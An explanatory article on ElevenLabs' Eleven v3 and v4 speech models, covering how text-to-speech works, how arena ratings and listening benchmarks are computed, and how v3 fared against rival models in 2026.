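# Eleven v4 and Eleven v3: ElevenLabs' rebuilt speech model and its control over expression

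## How text-to-speech models work and how their quality is judged

Eleven v3 and Eleven v4 are text-to-speech (TTS) models from the voice-technology company ElevenLabs. They turn written text into spoken audio. ElevenLabs released v3 as a test version in June 2025 and as a finished product in early 2026. It launched v4 and a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo, on 28 September 2026.

Eleven v3 and Eleven v4 both aim to make synthetic speech more expressive. When v3 first appeared, ElevenLabs saw a lack of expressiveness as the main obstacle for synthetic voices, and no longer sound quality, as The Decoder reported in *Elevenlabs' Eleven v3 lets AI voices whisper, laugh and express emotions naturally*. Prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, loudness and pauses of speech, conveys much of the emotion in a voice. So it helps to know where a TTS system's prosody comes from and how to tell whether one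 model's prosody is better than another's.

### From text to sound

ElevenLabs has published little about how its models work, so this section uses a competitor's system as an example. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes in detail a speech model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. ElevenLabs' models may differ at any stage.

Written symbols can be ambiguous, so text needs some work before a model can speak it. In *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, ElevenLabs' announcement of the finished v3, Reeve gives the example of the phone number "+49 170 9876543". A phone number should be read digit by digit, but on a balance sheet the last seven digits would be read as a sum of nearly ten million. Some systems rewrite numbers, dates and symbols as words in a separate step called text normalisation, while others leave this to the main model. A tokenizer then splits the text into short pieces, keeping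 common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments, and gives each piece a number, since a neural network can only compute with numbers.

The other input is a voice. A component that MiniMax calls the speaker encoder takes a recording of any length, without a transcript, and converts it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that captures the timbre and some of the speaking style. Many developers borrow this component from speaker-verification software, which checks whether a caller is who they claim to be. MiniMax instead trained its encoder together with the rest of the model, reasoning that telling people apart and imitating one of them are different tasks.

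A user can stop there, which MiniMax calls zero-shot cloning, or also supply a transcribed clip of the speaker for the model to continue from, which it calls one-shot. On an English test set, the extra clip raised similarity to the original speaker from 0.692 to 0.738, where 1 is the maximum, but it also raised the word error rate, the share of words that an automatic transcriber gets wrong, from 1.65% to 1.90%. According to MiniMax, the clip pulls the new speech towards its own prosody, while the vector alone leaves more freedom to fit the delivery to the text. These differences are small, and MiniMax gives no figures for its remark that listeners also found the zero-shot speech more natural. Still, the more closely any expressive model copies one recording, the less room it probably has to make that person whisper or shout.

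The system then generates the speech. A second of audio holds tens of thousands of measurements, which are hard to predict one at a time, so MiniMax compresses speech into 25 audio tokens per second, each from a fixed set. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts each token from the text, the speaker vector and all the tokens so far. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The Transformer outputs probabilities for the next token and the system samples from them, so the same script can sound slightly different each time. MiniMax says most of the emotional expression also arises at this stage.

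Twenty-five tokens a second are too coarse to play back, so a second network, a flow-matching model, fills in the detail. It starts from random noise and shifts it step by step towards a fine-grained description of the sound, guided by the Transformer's output and the speaker vector. Diffusion models, which are closely related, learn to remove noise added during training. A decoder then turns the description into a waveform. Many systems use a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, as the description. MiniMax replaced it with a representation trained jointly with the decoder, because a spectrogram loses detail and so limits the final quality.

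Some TTS systems skip the token-by-token stage and generate the whole utterance by gradual refinement. This is fast, but they need another way to set how long each sound, or the whole sentence, will last. MiniMax, which itself sells an autoregressive model, argues that the usual ways either constrain naturalness or make the model less robust on difficult text, and it credits autoregressive models with better prosody.

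MiniMax added emotion control to this pipeline afterwards, with a small add-on module for each emotion. To train the modules, it collected recordings of the same text in different moods, so that the emotion would not depend on what the words mean. The user picks an emotion from a list and the system loads the matching module. MiniMax says this is more precise and stable than control through written descriptions, but again gives no figures. ElevenLabs instead has users write free-form directions into the script.

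### Why accurate speech can sound flat

*Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), ElevenLabs' launch post for v4, uses the line "I need you to stay calm" as an example. A doctor might say it gently to a frightened patient, and a character in a game might shout it to his squad before a battle. The words alone do not determine which delivery is right. Speech researchers call this a one-to-many problem, and it causes trouble even during training, because the recordings contain many deliveries of essentially the same text.

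A toy case shows how. Suppose that speakers end a certain sentence four semitones up in half of the recordings and four semitones down in the other half, and that a model must predict a single value *m* for the final pitch movement. The traditional training method minimises the squared error, which here averages

½(4 − *m*)² + ½(−4 − *m*)² = 16 + *m*².

The minimum is at *m* = 0, a level ending that none of the speakers produced. In general, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the data. *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis* (2019) calls the result "average prosody".

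Zhang, Merritt and colleagues at Amazon measured the effect in *Comparing normalizing flows and diffusion models for prosody and acoustic modelling* (2023). They trained three models on 200 hours of English speech, in expressive styles such as happiness and anger, to predict pitch and duration. The spread of pitch (the standard deviation of its logarithm) was 0.24 in the real recordings but only 0.14 for the model that minimised squared error. The other two models learned a distribution of possible deliveries and drew from it. The spread was 0.19 for the normalising flow, a relative of flow matching, and 0.21 for the diffusion model.

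Listeners noticed the difference, though less than one might expect from those numbers. They rated the averaging model 75.7 out of 100 for expressiveness and the other two 77.2 and 77.3. Their naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the models, or between the models and a version with the pitch and timing of the real recordings, although the gap widened for high-energy styles like anger. Speech can apparently lose about 40% of its pitch spread and still sound natural on average.

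Models that draw speech from a distribution have a temperature setting, which controls how far the draws stray from the most typical delivery. A high temperature gives more varied speech at some risk to quality, so developers who want reliable output have a reason to lower it, although this makes the intonation flatter.

MiniMax-Speech and its contemporaries draw their tokens in this way, so they mostly avoid the old averaging. But post-training, the further training that developers do after the main run to make outputs more reliable, can make speech flat again. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes a case in which researchers rewarded a model only for speech that an automatic transcriber could transcribe correctly. Transcription errors fell to the lowest level of any variant they tried, but the pitch variation shrank towards a monotone that listeners found unnatural. This makes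 sense, because the reward didn't measure expressiveness. When the researchers added a second reward for similarity to the speaker, training became unstable and the model produced recordings that went on long after the text had ended. Error rates also ignore delivery when they are used to judge quality. On the English test above, real human recordings had a word error rate of 2.14%, worse than MiniMax's synthetic ones.

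In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, presented at the speech-research conference Interspeech 2025, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues tested how much pitch variation matters to listeners. They used software to cut the pitch variation in recordings of three human speakers to 30% of the original, leaving timing and loudness unchanged. They also cloned the three voices with ElevenLabs and two open-source systems, StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2. One group of 28 listeners rated all the versions for naturalness from 0 to 100, and another group of 27 rated how much each sounded like the original speaker.

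The flattened human recordings scored significantly lower than the untouched ones on both naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They were level with the XTTS-v2 clones in naturalness and statistically indistinguishable from both open-source systems in similarity. So a real voice with most of its melody removed scores about as well as a middling clone. The recordings were flattened more than the speech from Amazon's averaging model, which may be why naturalness fell here but not there. The pitch software may also have added artefacts.

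The ElevenLabs clones did not differ significantly from human speech in either task. But each task had fewer than thirty listeners, so a small difference could easily have gone undetected. The clips were also short, and the team chose its systems in October 2024, before v3 existed. Bakkouche and colleagues did not analyse the clones' pitch contours, and they do not claim that flat pitch made the weaker clones perform worse.

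### How votes become ratings

For decades, researchers asked listeners to grade speech from 1 to 5 and averaged the grades. But people use the scale differently, so the average depends on who takes part. It is easier for listeners to hear two clips of the same text, without knowing which models produced them, and choose the better one. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 such votes from over 1,900 people on seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages.

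To get from votes to a ranking, statisticians usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives every system a strength *s* and assumes that system A beats system B with probability *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B). The strengths that make the observed votes most probable are the estimate. For display, the strengths go onto the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. Only the gap between two ratings then matters:

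expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win 50% of the time. With a gap of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so the higher-rated model wins 1 / 1.75, or about 57% of the time, which is close to a tie. With a gap of 191 points, 10^(−191/400) is about 0.333, so the higher-rated model wins 1 / 1.333, or about 75% of the time, which is three wins for every loss.

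A win rate measures how often people prefer a model, not how strongly. A model might win three votes in four because it is slightly better on nearly every sentence, or because it is much better on half of them and no different on the rest. The method also gives each model a single score, which hides how its quality varies between kinds of sentence. In Anand and colleagues' data, MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD came fifth of seven overall but first on the sentences they wrote as stress tests.

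The ratings are also subject to sampling error. Anand and colleagues resampled their votes at random 500 times, refitted the ratings each time and took the range that covered 95% of the results as a confidence interval. They count one system as better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. With 100 to 200 raters, the order of the systems was already stable, but the intervals were about 17 to 21 points wide on average, so small gaps between closely ranked systems are unreliable.

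### The two Artificial Analysis arenas

The votes that matter most for v3 and v4 come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes its two public rankings. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model speaks with eight of its own maker's stock voices, two for each combination of gender (male or female) and accent (US or UK). Artificial Analysis picks prominent, neutral voices, though makers may request particular ones. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same eight professionally recorded voices, which span the same combinations. This arena also includes nine languages besides English, with two reference voices for each.

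The rest of the procedure is the same for both. The prompts fall into four categories (customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and assistants) and include difficult material such as strings of letters and digits. Each model generates its clips once, and Artificial Analysis gives them the same format and loudness, since people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings. The listener hears two clips in random order, without model names, and must pick one, with no option for a tie. Most of the published ratings come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the US or the UK. If a developer materially updates a model, the new version enters the ranking without the old version's votes.

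Artificial Analysis estimates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry method and publishes them with 95% confidence intervals. In early August 2026, the intervals on its *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which covers the Provider Voice Arena, ranged from ±11 to ±20 points. The company also lists a range of plausible ranks for each model. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, listed fifth, had a range of third to ninth.

MiniMax's own paper overstated its model's lead in the arena. In May 2025 the model ranked first with 1,153 points, and MiniMax wrote of a "clear user preference" over models from OpenAI and ElevenLabs. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD had 1,151 points. A two-point gap means an expected win rate of 50.3%, and the interval around MiniMax's score was 24 points either way. Against ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, which had 1,116 points, MiniMax's expected win rate was about 55%.

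By August 2026 the same MiniMax model had dropped to 1,109 and TTS-1 HD to 1,102. A model's rating can drop even if the model gets no worse, because Artificial Analysis fixes one model in each arena at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it. Scores from the two arenas therefore can't be compared, and comparing a model's score from last year with its score today is of little use. Only the difference between two models' scores on the same leaderboard at the same time translates into a win rate.

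The Provider Voice Arena tests the model and voices together, as a customer gets them, so a model may do well there partly because its maker hired pleasant voices. Artificial Analysis' *Best Controlled Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* describes the purpose of the Controlled Voice Arena as "isolating model quality from voice selection". However, its results also depend on how well a model clones a voice, and some models accept the full reference recording while others accept only a cut of perhaps 5 to 15 seconds. Since people vote for the speech they prefer, a clone could win by sounding nicer than the person it is supposed to copy.

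A separate test measures pronunciation. All models read the same sentences, which contain things like "Chapter XVII" or an email address, and at least three reviewers judge nearly every clip. The score is the share of judgements that accept the reading, excluding those where the reviewer could not tell.

Expression has no such test, and the arenas capture it only through the overall vote, which it probably does influence. Anand and colleagues had raters choose a winner and then compare the same two clips on six qualities. Judgements of expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted the winner, though having already chosen one may have influenced these later judgements. The arena vote is quick and loosely worded. On Artificial Analysis' voting page, *Speech Arena*, voters choose the "preferred voice" and can decide after three seconds of each clip, which is too short to hear a mood build.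 The leaderboard page describes the same vote as a choice of which clip sounds more natural.

A natural-sounding voice does not always suit its role. In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2026), 150 listeners rated speech from five TTS systems for human-likeness and for how convincing it was in a given role. The two ratings rose together for an actor (correlation 0.47), were almost unrelated for an animated character (0.08), and moved in opposite directions for an AI assistant (−0.44). Listeners also found assistants less convincing when their pitch ranged more widely. The exact figures may not hold up, because the study covered only five systems and the raters agreed with each other rather poorly. But the results make it hard to treat a high arena score as proof that a model can act, or to assume that more emotion is better in every role.

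Neither arena measures whether a model followed instructions, because voters compare two clips of the same text without seeing any instruction. A model that murmurs a line its user wanted shouted can still win the vote if the murmur sounds good. Anand and colleagues also tested their seven systems, including v3, without any directions about style. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026), a paper on a system that creates voices from written descriptions, did test this. Listeners heard pairs of clips for 100 instructions and judged separately which clip they preferred overall, which sounded more like real human speech, and which followed the instruction better.

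## June 2025 to February 2026: what Eleven v3 introduced and where it fell short

Before v3, ElevenLabs customers had to choose between quality and speed. Multilingual v2, launched in 2023 for work like audiobooks, games and video, was the quality model, and it can keep the same voice across almost 30 languages. The fast models, Flash v2.5 and Turbo v2.5, suit software that talks with people live. In October 2025 ElevenLabs listed latencies of about 75 milliseconds for Flash and 250 to 300 for Turbo. The Flash figure is inference latency, the time the model itself takes, so a caller waits longer. Flash also trades some expression for speed, and ElevenLabs' *Meet Flash* rates it slightly below the Turbo models in quality and emotional depth.

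ElevenLabs had advertised Multilingual v2 as "emotionally rich", but in its 2025 launch post for v3, *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, it wrote that its existing models struggled with exaggerated emotion, interruptions and believable back-and-forth between speakers. For Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, the complaint is also personal. He and his co-founder Piotr Dabkowski grew up in Poland, where one monotone male voice reads every part in a dubbed film, as Air Street Press' *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier* recounts from a talk Staniszewski gave in London in 2025. Eleven v3 was supposed to let users direct a voice the way a filmmaker directs an actor.

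### What the alpha added

ElevenLabs released v3 in June 2025 as an alpha (an early test version), which it also called a research preview. At first, people could use it only on the company's website.

The main new feature was the audio tag, an instruction in square brackets inside the script. One of the company's examples is "[whispers] Something's coming… [sighs] I can feel it." Some tags name an emotion, like [sorrowful], and others a way of speaking, like [shouts]. Users can also request an accent, singing, a reaction like clearing the throat, or a sound effect such as a gunshot or a creaking door. They can combine tags, as in [happily][shouts].

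There is no complete list of tags. *Prompting Eleven v3 (alpha)*, ElevenLabs' guide from August 2025, suggests a few dozen, adds that many more probably work, and tells users to experiment. So v3 has probably learned to connect descriptions with sounds in some general way, whereas MiniMax trained a separate module for each emotion it offers. This gives users a lot of freedom, but it also means that nobody, including ElevenLabs, can predict exactly what a new tag will do.

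A tag can go anywhere in the script, so the delivery can change mid-sentence. In one ElevenLabs demo, a football commentator starts out excited and is shouting by the time the striker has beaten two defenders. In another, a speaker whispers an aside and then switches to an Australian accent. ElevenLabs chose these demos itself, so they don't show how often v3 performs this well.

The alpha also had a dialogue mode for several speakers. The user supplies a list of turns, each with a voice and a text, and v3 produces the conversation as one recording. With earlier models, a user would have had to generate each line separately and join the clips, and a line generated alone can't reflect the mood of the line before it. ElevenLabs says the dialogue mode matches prosody and emotion between the voices and handles interruptions automatically. The mode's documentation, *Text to Dialogue*, sets no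 limit on the number of speakers.

Finally, v3 expanded ElevenLabs' support from 33 languages to more than 70, and its coverage of the world's population from 60% to 90%, according to the launch announcement in Digital Terminal's *ElevenLabs Unveils Eleven v3 (Alpha) Text to Speech Model*. The list in ElevenLabs' *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?* has 74 entries. The additions include Bengali, Urdu, Swahili and Persian.

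Quality probably varies by language. In a short, informal test of the alpha in German, The Decoder heard some expressiveness but also weaknesses, and found the English voices much more convincing. ElevenLabs had offered German since before Multilingual v2, so if German lagged behind English, Lingala or Chichewa may well lag further. The launch post gives no quality figures for individual languages.

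### The first "new architecture"

In its 2025 announcement, ElevenLabs described v3 as "built on a new architecture", and in the launch post it said it had built the model from the ground up. It repeated the claim in September 2026, when it described v4 as built on an entirely new architecture.

ElevenLabs said very little about what was new in v3's architecture. The company's *What are Eleven v3 Audio Tags* credits the architecture with a deeper understanding of context, which helps v3 follow emotional cues and changes of speaker. But several quite different designs could produce that behavior.

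The most concrete statement about v3's design is in ElevenLabs' help document *Understanding latency*. An April 2026 version says that v3 is slower than the Flash models because it is a larger model with a "higher-fidelity voice codec". A codec compresses speech into a compact code, such as the 25 audio tokens per second in MiniMax's system, and turns that code back into sound. If v3 also generates speech token by token, both differences would slow it down, because a larger network takes longer to generate each token and a more faithful code may need more tokens for each second of speech. But ElevenLabs has not said whether v3 works this way, and the document doesn't give the model's size or the codec's rate.

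Some of the improvement may come from scale. According to the Air Street Press account of Staniszewski's talk, audio models used to be small and relied more on clever design than on large amounts of data, but this was changing. A bigger network with more training data could well follow emotional cues better even with a conventional design. Without a comparison of the old and new designs at the same size, outsiders can't tell how much of v3's expressiveness comes from its architecture.

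### The limits ElevenLabs stated

ElevenLabs acknowledged the alpha's problems in a section of the launch post called "When not to use v3". The company warned that the model needs more prompt engineering than its predecessors, meaning more trial and error with the wording of the script. It also said that v3 was too slow and unreliable for live conversation, and recommended its earlier Turbo and Flash models for that.

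The prompting guide gives a better idea of what "unreliable" meant. Very short scripts were more likely to give inconsistent results, so the company encouraged users to try more than 250 characters, or roughly 40 English words. That's awkward for a video game, where many lines are only a few words long. The guide also describes a stability setting with three positions:

- Creative is the most expressive, but prone to hallucinations, which in a speech model usually means words or noises that aren't in the script.
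- Natural stays closest to the original recording of the voice.
- Robust is consistent, but responds less to directions. ElevenLabs compares it to v2.

So a user who wanted the old model's steadiness had to give up part of what was new in v3. This resembles the temperature trade-off in other speech models, although ElevenLabs doesn't say that the setting changes the temperature.

The usual remedy for a poor result was to generate the audio again. In its Text to Dialogue documentation, ElevenLabs says that a good result may take several attempts and advises developers to generate multiple versions and let the user pick one. Fixing the random seed, the number used to start the model's random choices, reduces the differences between versions but doesn't entirely remove them. ElevenLabs reports that regenerating a clip solves roughly half of all quality problems in its internal benchmarks, but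 it doesn't say which models it tested. An audiobook producer has time to regenerate clips, but a phone agent has to play the first version to the caller, so even a much faster v3 would have been risky for live calls.

Results also depended on the choice of voice, which ElevenLabs calls the most important parameter in v3. The company warns that tags work badly when the delivery they specify is very different from the voice's own recordings. For example, a whispering voice won't shout in response to [shout], and a serious, professional voice may not respond well to [giggles]. One would expect this from a model that takes the speaker's timbre and style from the same recording.

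The company therefore advised people cloning a voice to record a wider range of emotions than before. It also warned that voices in its shared library might give more variable results with v3 than with the v2 and v2.5 models. It listed more than 22 voices that it considered excellent for v3, from a library that then held more than 3,000. Others might also work, but customers who had already chosen a voice couldn't assume that it would.

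### The problem with professional clones

ElevenLabs also warned that Professional Voice Clones might sound worse with v3 than with earlier models. To make one, the company fine-tunes its models on recordings of the speaker, training them further on that one voice. The result is supposed to be a more faithful copy than an Instant Voice Clone, which is quick to make. ElevenLabs recommended an instant clone or an invented voice to anyone who needed v3's new features, and promised a fix for professional clones "in the near future".

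As a result, an actor or narrator who had paid for the best available copy of their voice had to choose between keeping the likeness with Multilingual v2 and switching to an instant clone to get v3's whispers and laughs. Air Street Press reports that Staniszewski used his own voice to test whether accents and cadence came out right, so the company evidently cared about offering both likeness and expression.

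It's unclear when the fix arrived. In April 2026, two months after v3 had left alpha, ElevenLabs' help page for owners of professional clones, *How do I add or upgrade the models*, still listed only Flash, Turbo and Multilingual v2 as models that train on a clone. The page's screenshots date from June 2025, though, so the company may just have forgotten to update it. Reeve's February 2026 announcement of the finished v3 doesn't mention clones.

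### The API release in August 2025

On 20 August 2025, ElevenLabs made v3 available through its API, which lets developers call the model from their own software (ElevenLabs, *Changelog*, 2025). It opened the dialogue mode to all developers the same day. Until then, developers had to contact the sales team for early access.

Customers could now build v3 into products, but it was less clear whether they could sell the results. ElevenLabs' *What is Eleven v3 (Alpha)?* cites the company's terms for test products and says that nobody may use speech from the alpha commercially or in a production environment. Yet the launch post had recommended v3 to people working on videos and audiobooks, and the October 2025 documentation for Text to Dialogue, a feature that only v3 has, tells paying subscribers that they may use their audio commercially. That permission reads like standard text about all of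 the company's models, so the specific ban probably applied, and a careful studio would have used the alpha only for experiments.

v3's length limit also made long recordings laborious. In October 2025, v3 accepted 3,000 characters at a time, compared with 10,000 for Multilingual v2, which ElevenLabs still described as its most stable model for long recordings.

### General availability and the 72% figure

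ElevenLabs took v3 out of alpha on 2 February 2026, saying it was more stable and accurate and had lower latency. In its post that day, the company also said the model was ready for commercial use, according to Blockchain News' *ElevenLabs Eleven v3 Latest Update*.

The only evidence for greater stability is Reeve's statement in the announcement that users in testing preferred the new version to the alpha 72% of the time. A 72% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of about 164 points. MiniMax's model led Multilingual v2 by only 37 points when it topped the Artificial Analysis arena in 2025. If the 72% is representative, v3 improved a lot in eight months.

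But Reeve doesn't say how many people took part or how many votes they cast. The 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way with 100 independent votes, and about 3 with 1,000. Even the wider margin leaves a clear majority for the new version, so sample size probably matters less than the other details Reeve leaves out: which scripts, voices and languages the company used, whether listeners knew which version they were hearing, and whether the scripts contained audio tags.

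It's also odd to use a preference vote as evidence of stability. Listeners may have preferred the new version because it made fewer mistakes, had more pleasant voices, or read numbers correctly. A direct test would have generated the same script many times and counted the failures. Developers can also make a speech model more reliable by making it less varied, and the 72% result doesn't show whether the new version still followed tags as readily as the alpha did.

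Reeve gives much more detail on the second improvement, the reading of numbers and symbols. Older models sometimes read the last seven digits of a phone number as one number in the millions, while the new version reads them one by one. The older models also read "SO₂" as "sulfur double" and a basketball score of 102-98 as a subtraction. The worst of Reeve's examples is ¥250,000, which they read as 25,000 yen, because a listener is less likely to notice a wrong price than a phrase like "sulfur double."

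On an internal benchmark of 27 categories in eight languages, the error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.9%, a reduction of 68%. Reeve publishes separate figures for seven of the categories:

| Category | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic coordinates | 46.2% | 17.5% |
| Chemical formulas | 45.6% | 0.6% |
| URLs and email addresses | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Mathematical expressions | 23.8% | 6.9% |
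| ISBNs (book numbers) | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Phone numbers | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Licence plates | 14.4% | 1.2% |

These seven categories seem to be a flattering selection. Their average error rate fell by 85%, from 30.1% to 4.4%. If every category counts equally towards the overall figure, which Reeve doesn't specify, the average for the other twenty fell by only half, from about 10.1% to about 5.1%, which is still higher than the average for the seven. That is a real improvement, but a customer whose scripts are full of dates or currencies shouldn't expect the near-perfect scores for phone numbers and ISBNs.

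Reeve doesn't explain how the company achieved this. It may have trained the speech model further, or added a separate step to normalise the text first. If it added a separate step, the gain wouldn't be evidence that the speech model itself had improved.

Eleven v3 kept its older limits after leaving alpha. *What is Eleven v3?*, ElevenLabs' help page for the finished model, still describes it as slower and less consistent than the company's other models and advises against using it for live conversation. ElevenLabs did not publish a figure for the lower latency, but it did release the real-time version it had promised since June 2025, a separate model called Eleven v3 Conversational. *ElevenLabs Launches Expressive Mode for AI Voice Agents After $500M Raise* (Anderson, 2026) reports that this model came out on 10 February 2026 as part of the company's platform for voice agents. Two months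 later, ElevenLabs still told developers in its latency guide that there was "no way to get Eleven v3 quality at Flash speeds".

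## February to September 2026: rivals pass Eleven v3 and ElevenLabs previews v4 in Warsaw

Listeners rated v3 highly in the months after it left alpha. In late April 2026 it had 1,176 points in the Provider Voice Arena, where each model speaks with its own maker's stock voices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Eleven v3 Quality ELO, Speed & Price Analysis*. In early June Artificial Analysis still gave it 1,176, third among 71 models, behind Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max (1,208) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (1,204). Two months later v3 had fallen to tenth among 92.

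### From third place to tenth

The model itself had probably not got worse. On 2 August Artificial Analysis scored v3 at 1,173 points, plus or minus 12, so a three-point drop is within the margin of error. The gap between v3 and Zonos-v0.1, the February 2025 model that anchors the scale, had stayed about the same, while newer models had increased their lead over v3.

| Place | Model | Released | Rating | Expected win rate against v3 | Price per million characters |
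|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 | July 2026 | 1,229 | 58% | $10.00 |
| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | July 2026 | 1,227 | 58% | $27.60 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | April 2026 | 1,212 | 56% | $18.30 |
| 4 | Luna TTS | June 2026 | 1,205 | 55% | $80.00 |
| 5 | Sonic 3.5 | May 2026 | 1,202 | 54% | $49.00 |
| 6 | StepAudio 2.5 TTS | June 2026 | 1,199 | 54% | $85.00 |
| 7 | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | January 2026 | 1,196 | 53% | $26.00 |
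| 8 | Lightning V3.1 Pro (July version) | July 2026 | 1,190 | 52% | $19.50 |
| 9 | Realtime TTS-2 (research preview) | May 2026 | 1,189 | 52% | $20.80 |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | February 2026 | 1,173 | – | $100.00 |

Two of the nine models above v3 were already ahead of it in June. The other seven came out between May and July, so new products account for the whole drop. MiniMax's Speech 2.8 HD was now one point behind v3, compared with 12 points in June.

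Although v3 ranked tenth, it was not far behind the leader, Speechify's Simba 3.2. Simba's 56-point lead implies that listeners would prefer it to v3 about 58% of the time. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true gap is probably between 36 and 76 points, or a win rate of 55% to 61%. v3 led its predecessor, Multilingual v2, by 76 points, which is more than Simba's lead over v3.

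Price was arguably the bigger problem for ElevenLabs. All nine models ranked above v3 cost less, and Simba 3.2 cost a tenth as much. Reading a novel of half a million characters aloud would cost about $50 with v3 and $5 with Simba, before any retakes.

But the arena doesn't test how well a model follows directions, which is what ElevenLabs built v3 to do. A game studio that needs a character to whisper one line and scream the next would learn little from v3's tenth place.

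### Last place for likeness

Eleven v3 did much worse in a test by Hume AI, which at the time sold both speech models and listening tests. On 10 September 2026, Hume published a Voice Replication Leaderboard, which ranks models by how closely their clones resemble the original speaker. Hume had 11 models clone 25 reference voices and read seven prompts, and three human raters scored the results from 1 to 5. Fish Audio's s2-pro led with 4.03, followed by Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 with 3.70 and Multilingual v2 with 3.68. Eleven v3 came last with 2.91.

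These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026), a French summary of an article by the news site MarkTechPost. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no human reads them before publication, so the exact scores may be inaccurate. The summary also omits the length of the reference recordings in Hume's test, which could matter because ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of audio for an instant clone, while some rivals need only ten seconds.

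Still, the result fits ElevenLabs' warning about professional clones in v3. The gap of 0.77 points on a five-point scale is large compared with the 0.02 between second and third place. If each model read every prompt in every voice, its score is based on 175 clips, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

Hume had reasons to care how ElevenLabs did. In July it was still charging $50 to $150 per million characters for its speech model, Octave, according to Speechify's *Hume Octave 2 alternatives* (2026). Octave 2 had 1,052 points in the Artificial Analysis arena in August, 121 fewer than v3, so listeners would have preferred v3 about two times in three. On 2 October Hume announced that it would close Octave on 13 November and continue with evaluation, according to Cartesia's *ElevenLabs vs Hume AI*. (Speechify and Cartesia compete with both companies.) Hume sells listening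 tests that can evaluate voice cloning, so a surprising ranking is good advertising for them. None of this shows that Hume biased the test, and a grudge against ElevenLabs is an unlikely explanation because Multilingual v2 scored high.

### First place for sounding human

A different test with cloned voices gave nearly the opposite result. Vapi, whose platform developers use to build voice agents, runs the *Humanness Index*, in which listeners hear two models read the same customer-support prompt in a voice cloned from the same source. Without knowing which models they are hearing, they pick the one that sounds more human. On a scale where a real human gets 100, v3 scored 76 on 13 June, which put it fifth. By 15 October Vapi ranked it first with 97, level with Simba 3.2 and ahead of xAI's Grok TTS with 94.

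A rise of 21 points in four months is hard to reconcile with v3's flat score at Artificial Analysis. Perhaps the June figure was based on few votes, Vapi changed the mix of models, or ElevenLabs improved v3 after August. The October ranking is therefore weak evidence that v3 had become the best model available, but it makes it unlikely that v3's clones sounded bad.

They may simply have sounded like someone else. Vapi's listeners choose the more human voice, while Hume's raters judged how closely a voice resembled a particular speaker, so a clone can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 had a milder version of this problem. Le Fil IA reports that a test version got the best score for naturalness, 4.36, but came eighth for likeness. Likeness matters a great deal to an actor who licenses their voice, but hardly at all to a company that wants a pleasant support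 agent.

In Vapi's test, v3 did best at reading customer-support lines, a job for which ElevenLabs advised against using it. Over 50 trials, Vapi measured a median of 758 milliseconds before v3's first audio, compared with 428 for Simba 3.2 and 460 for Grok TTS.

### How separate are the qualities of a voice?

Researchers at Hume had already argued in July that a single score can't describe a speech model. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) compared 31 text-to-speech configurations, including v3, Multilingual v2 and Hume's own TADA. They wrote 496 prompts, had the systems generate each one three times, and collected 785,679 ratings from people who didn't know which system they were hearing. Each system normally used a default voice, which for v3 was Rachel.

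The benchmark consists of 30 tests in seven groups. In the expressiveness tests, raters judged, for example, whether a voice conveyed a requested emotion, sounded sarcastic when it should, or changed mood in the middle of a line. For voice identity, they heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, even if the speaker sounded furious or spoke very slowly in one of them. The reliability tests used drug names, strings of letters and digits, and other text that a listener has to hear correctly.

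Ayllon and colleagues conclude that naturalness, expressiveness, stability of identity and reliability are largely independent of each other. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest for expressiveness (3.64 out of 5) and acting (3.97) but was not among the top five for voice identity, where Fish Audio S2 and Sonic 3.5 tied for first with 3.53. Kokoro-82M, a small open model that was 118 points behind v3 in the August arena, came third for identity and first for keeping a voice stable over long recordings.

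"Largely independent" seems too strong, though. Three Gemini models appear in the top five for acting, expressiveness and reliability. If these qualities were unrelated, two lists of five from 31 systems would share less than one name on average. The three models are closely related, so they hardly count as separate cases, but Fish Audio S2 and Sonic 3.5 also both do well in identity, long-form stability and acoustic quality. The systems seem to fall into two groups, one good at performing and reading precisely and the other good at keeping one clean voice steady. Correlations between the seven dimensions would help settle this, but Ayllon and colleagues don't report them.

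The conclusion also suits Hume's business, since a buyer who trusts one public leaderboard has little need for custom evaluations. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents the benchmark as proof that there is no single best voice model, then offers to run such evaluations for customers. But Hume isn't the only source of evidence for the pattern, because v3's results with Artificial Analysis and Vapi also differ depending on what the listeners had to judge.

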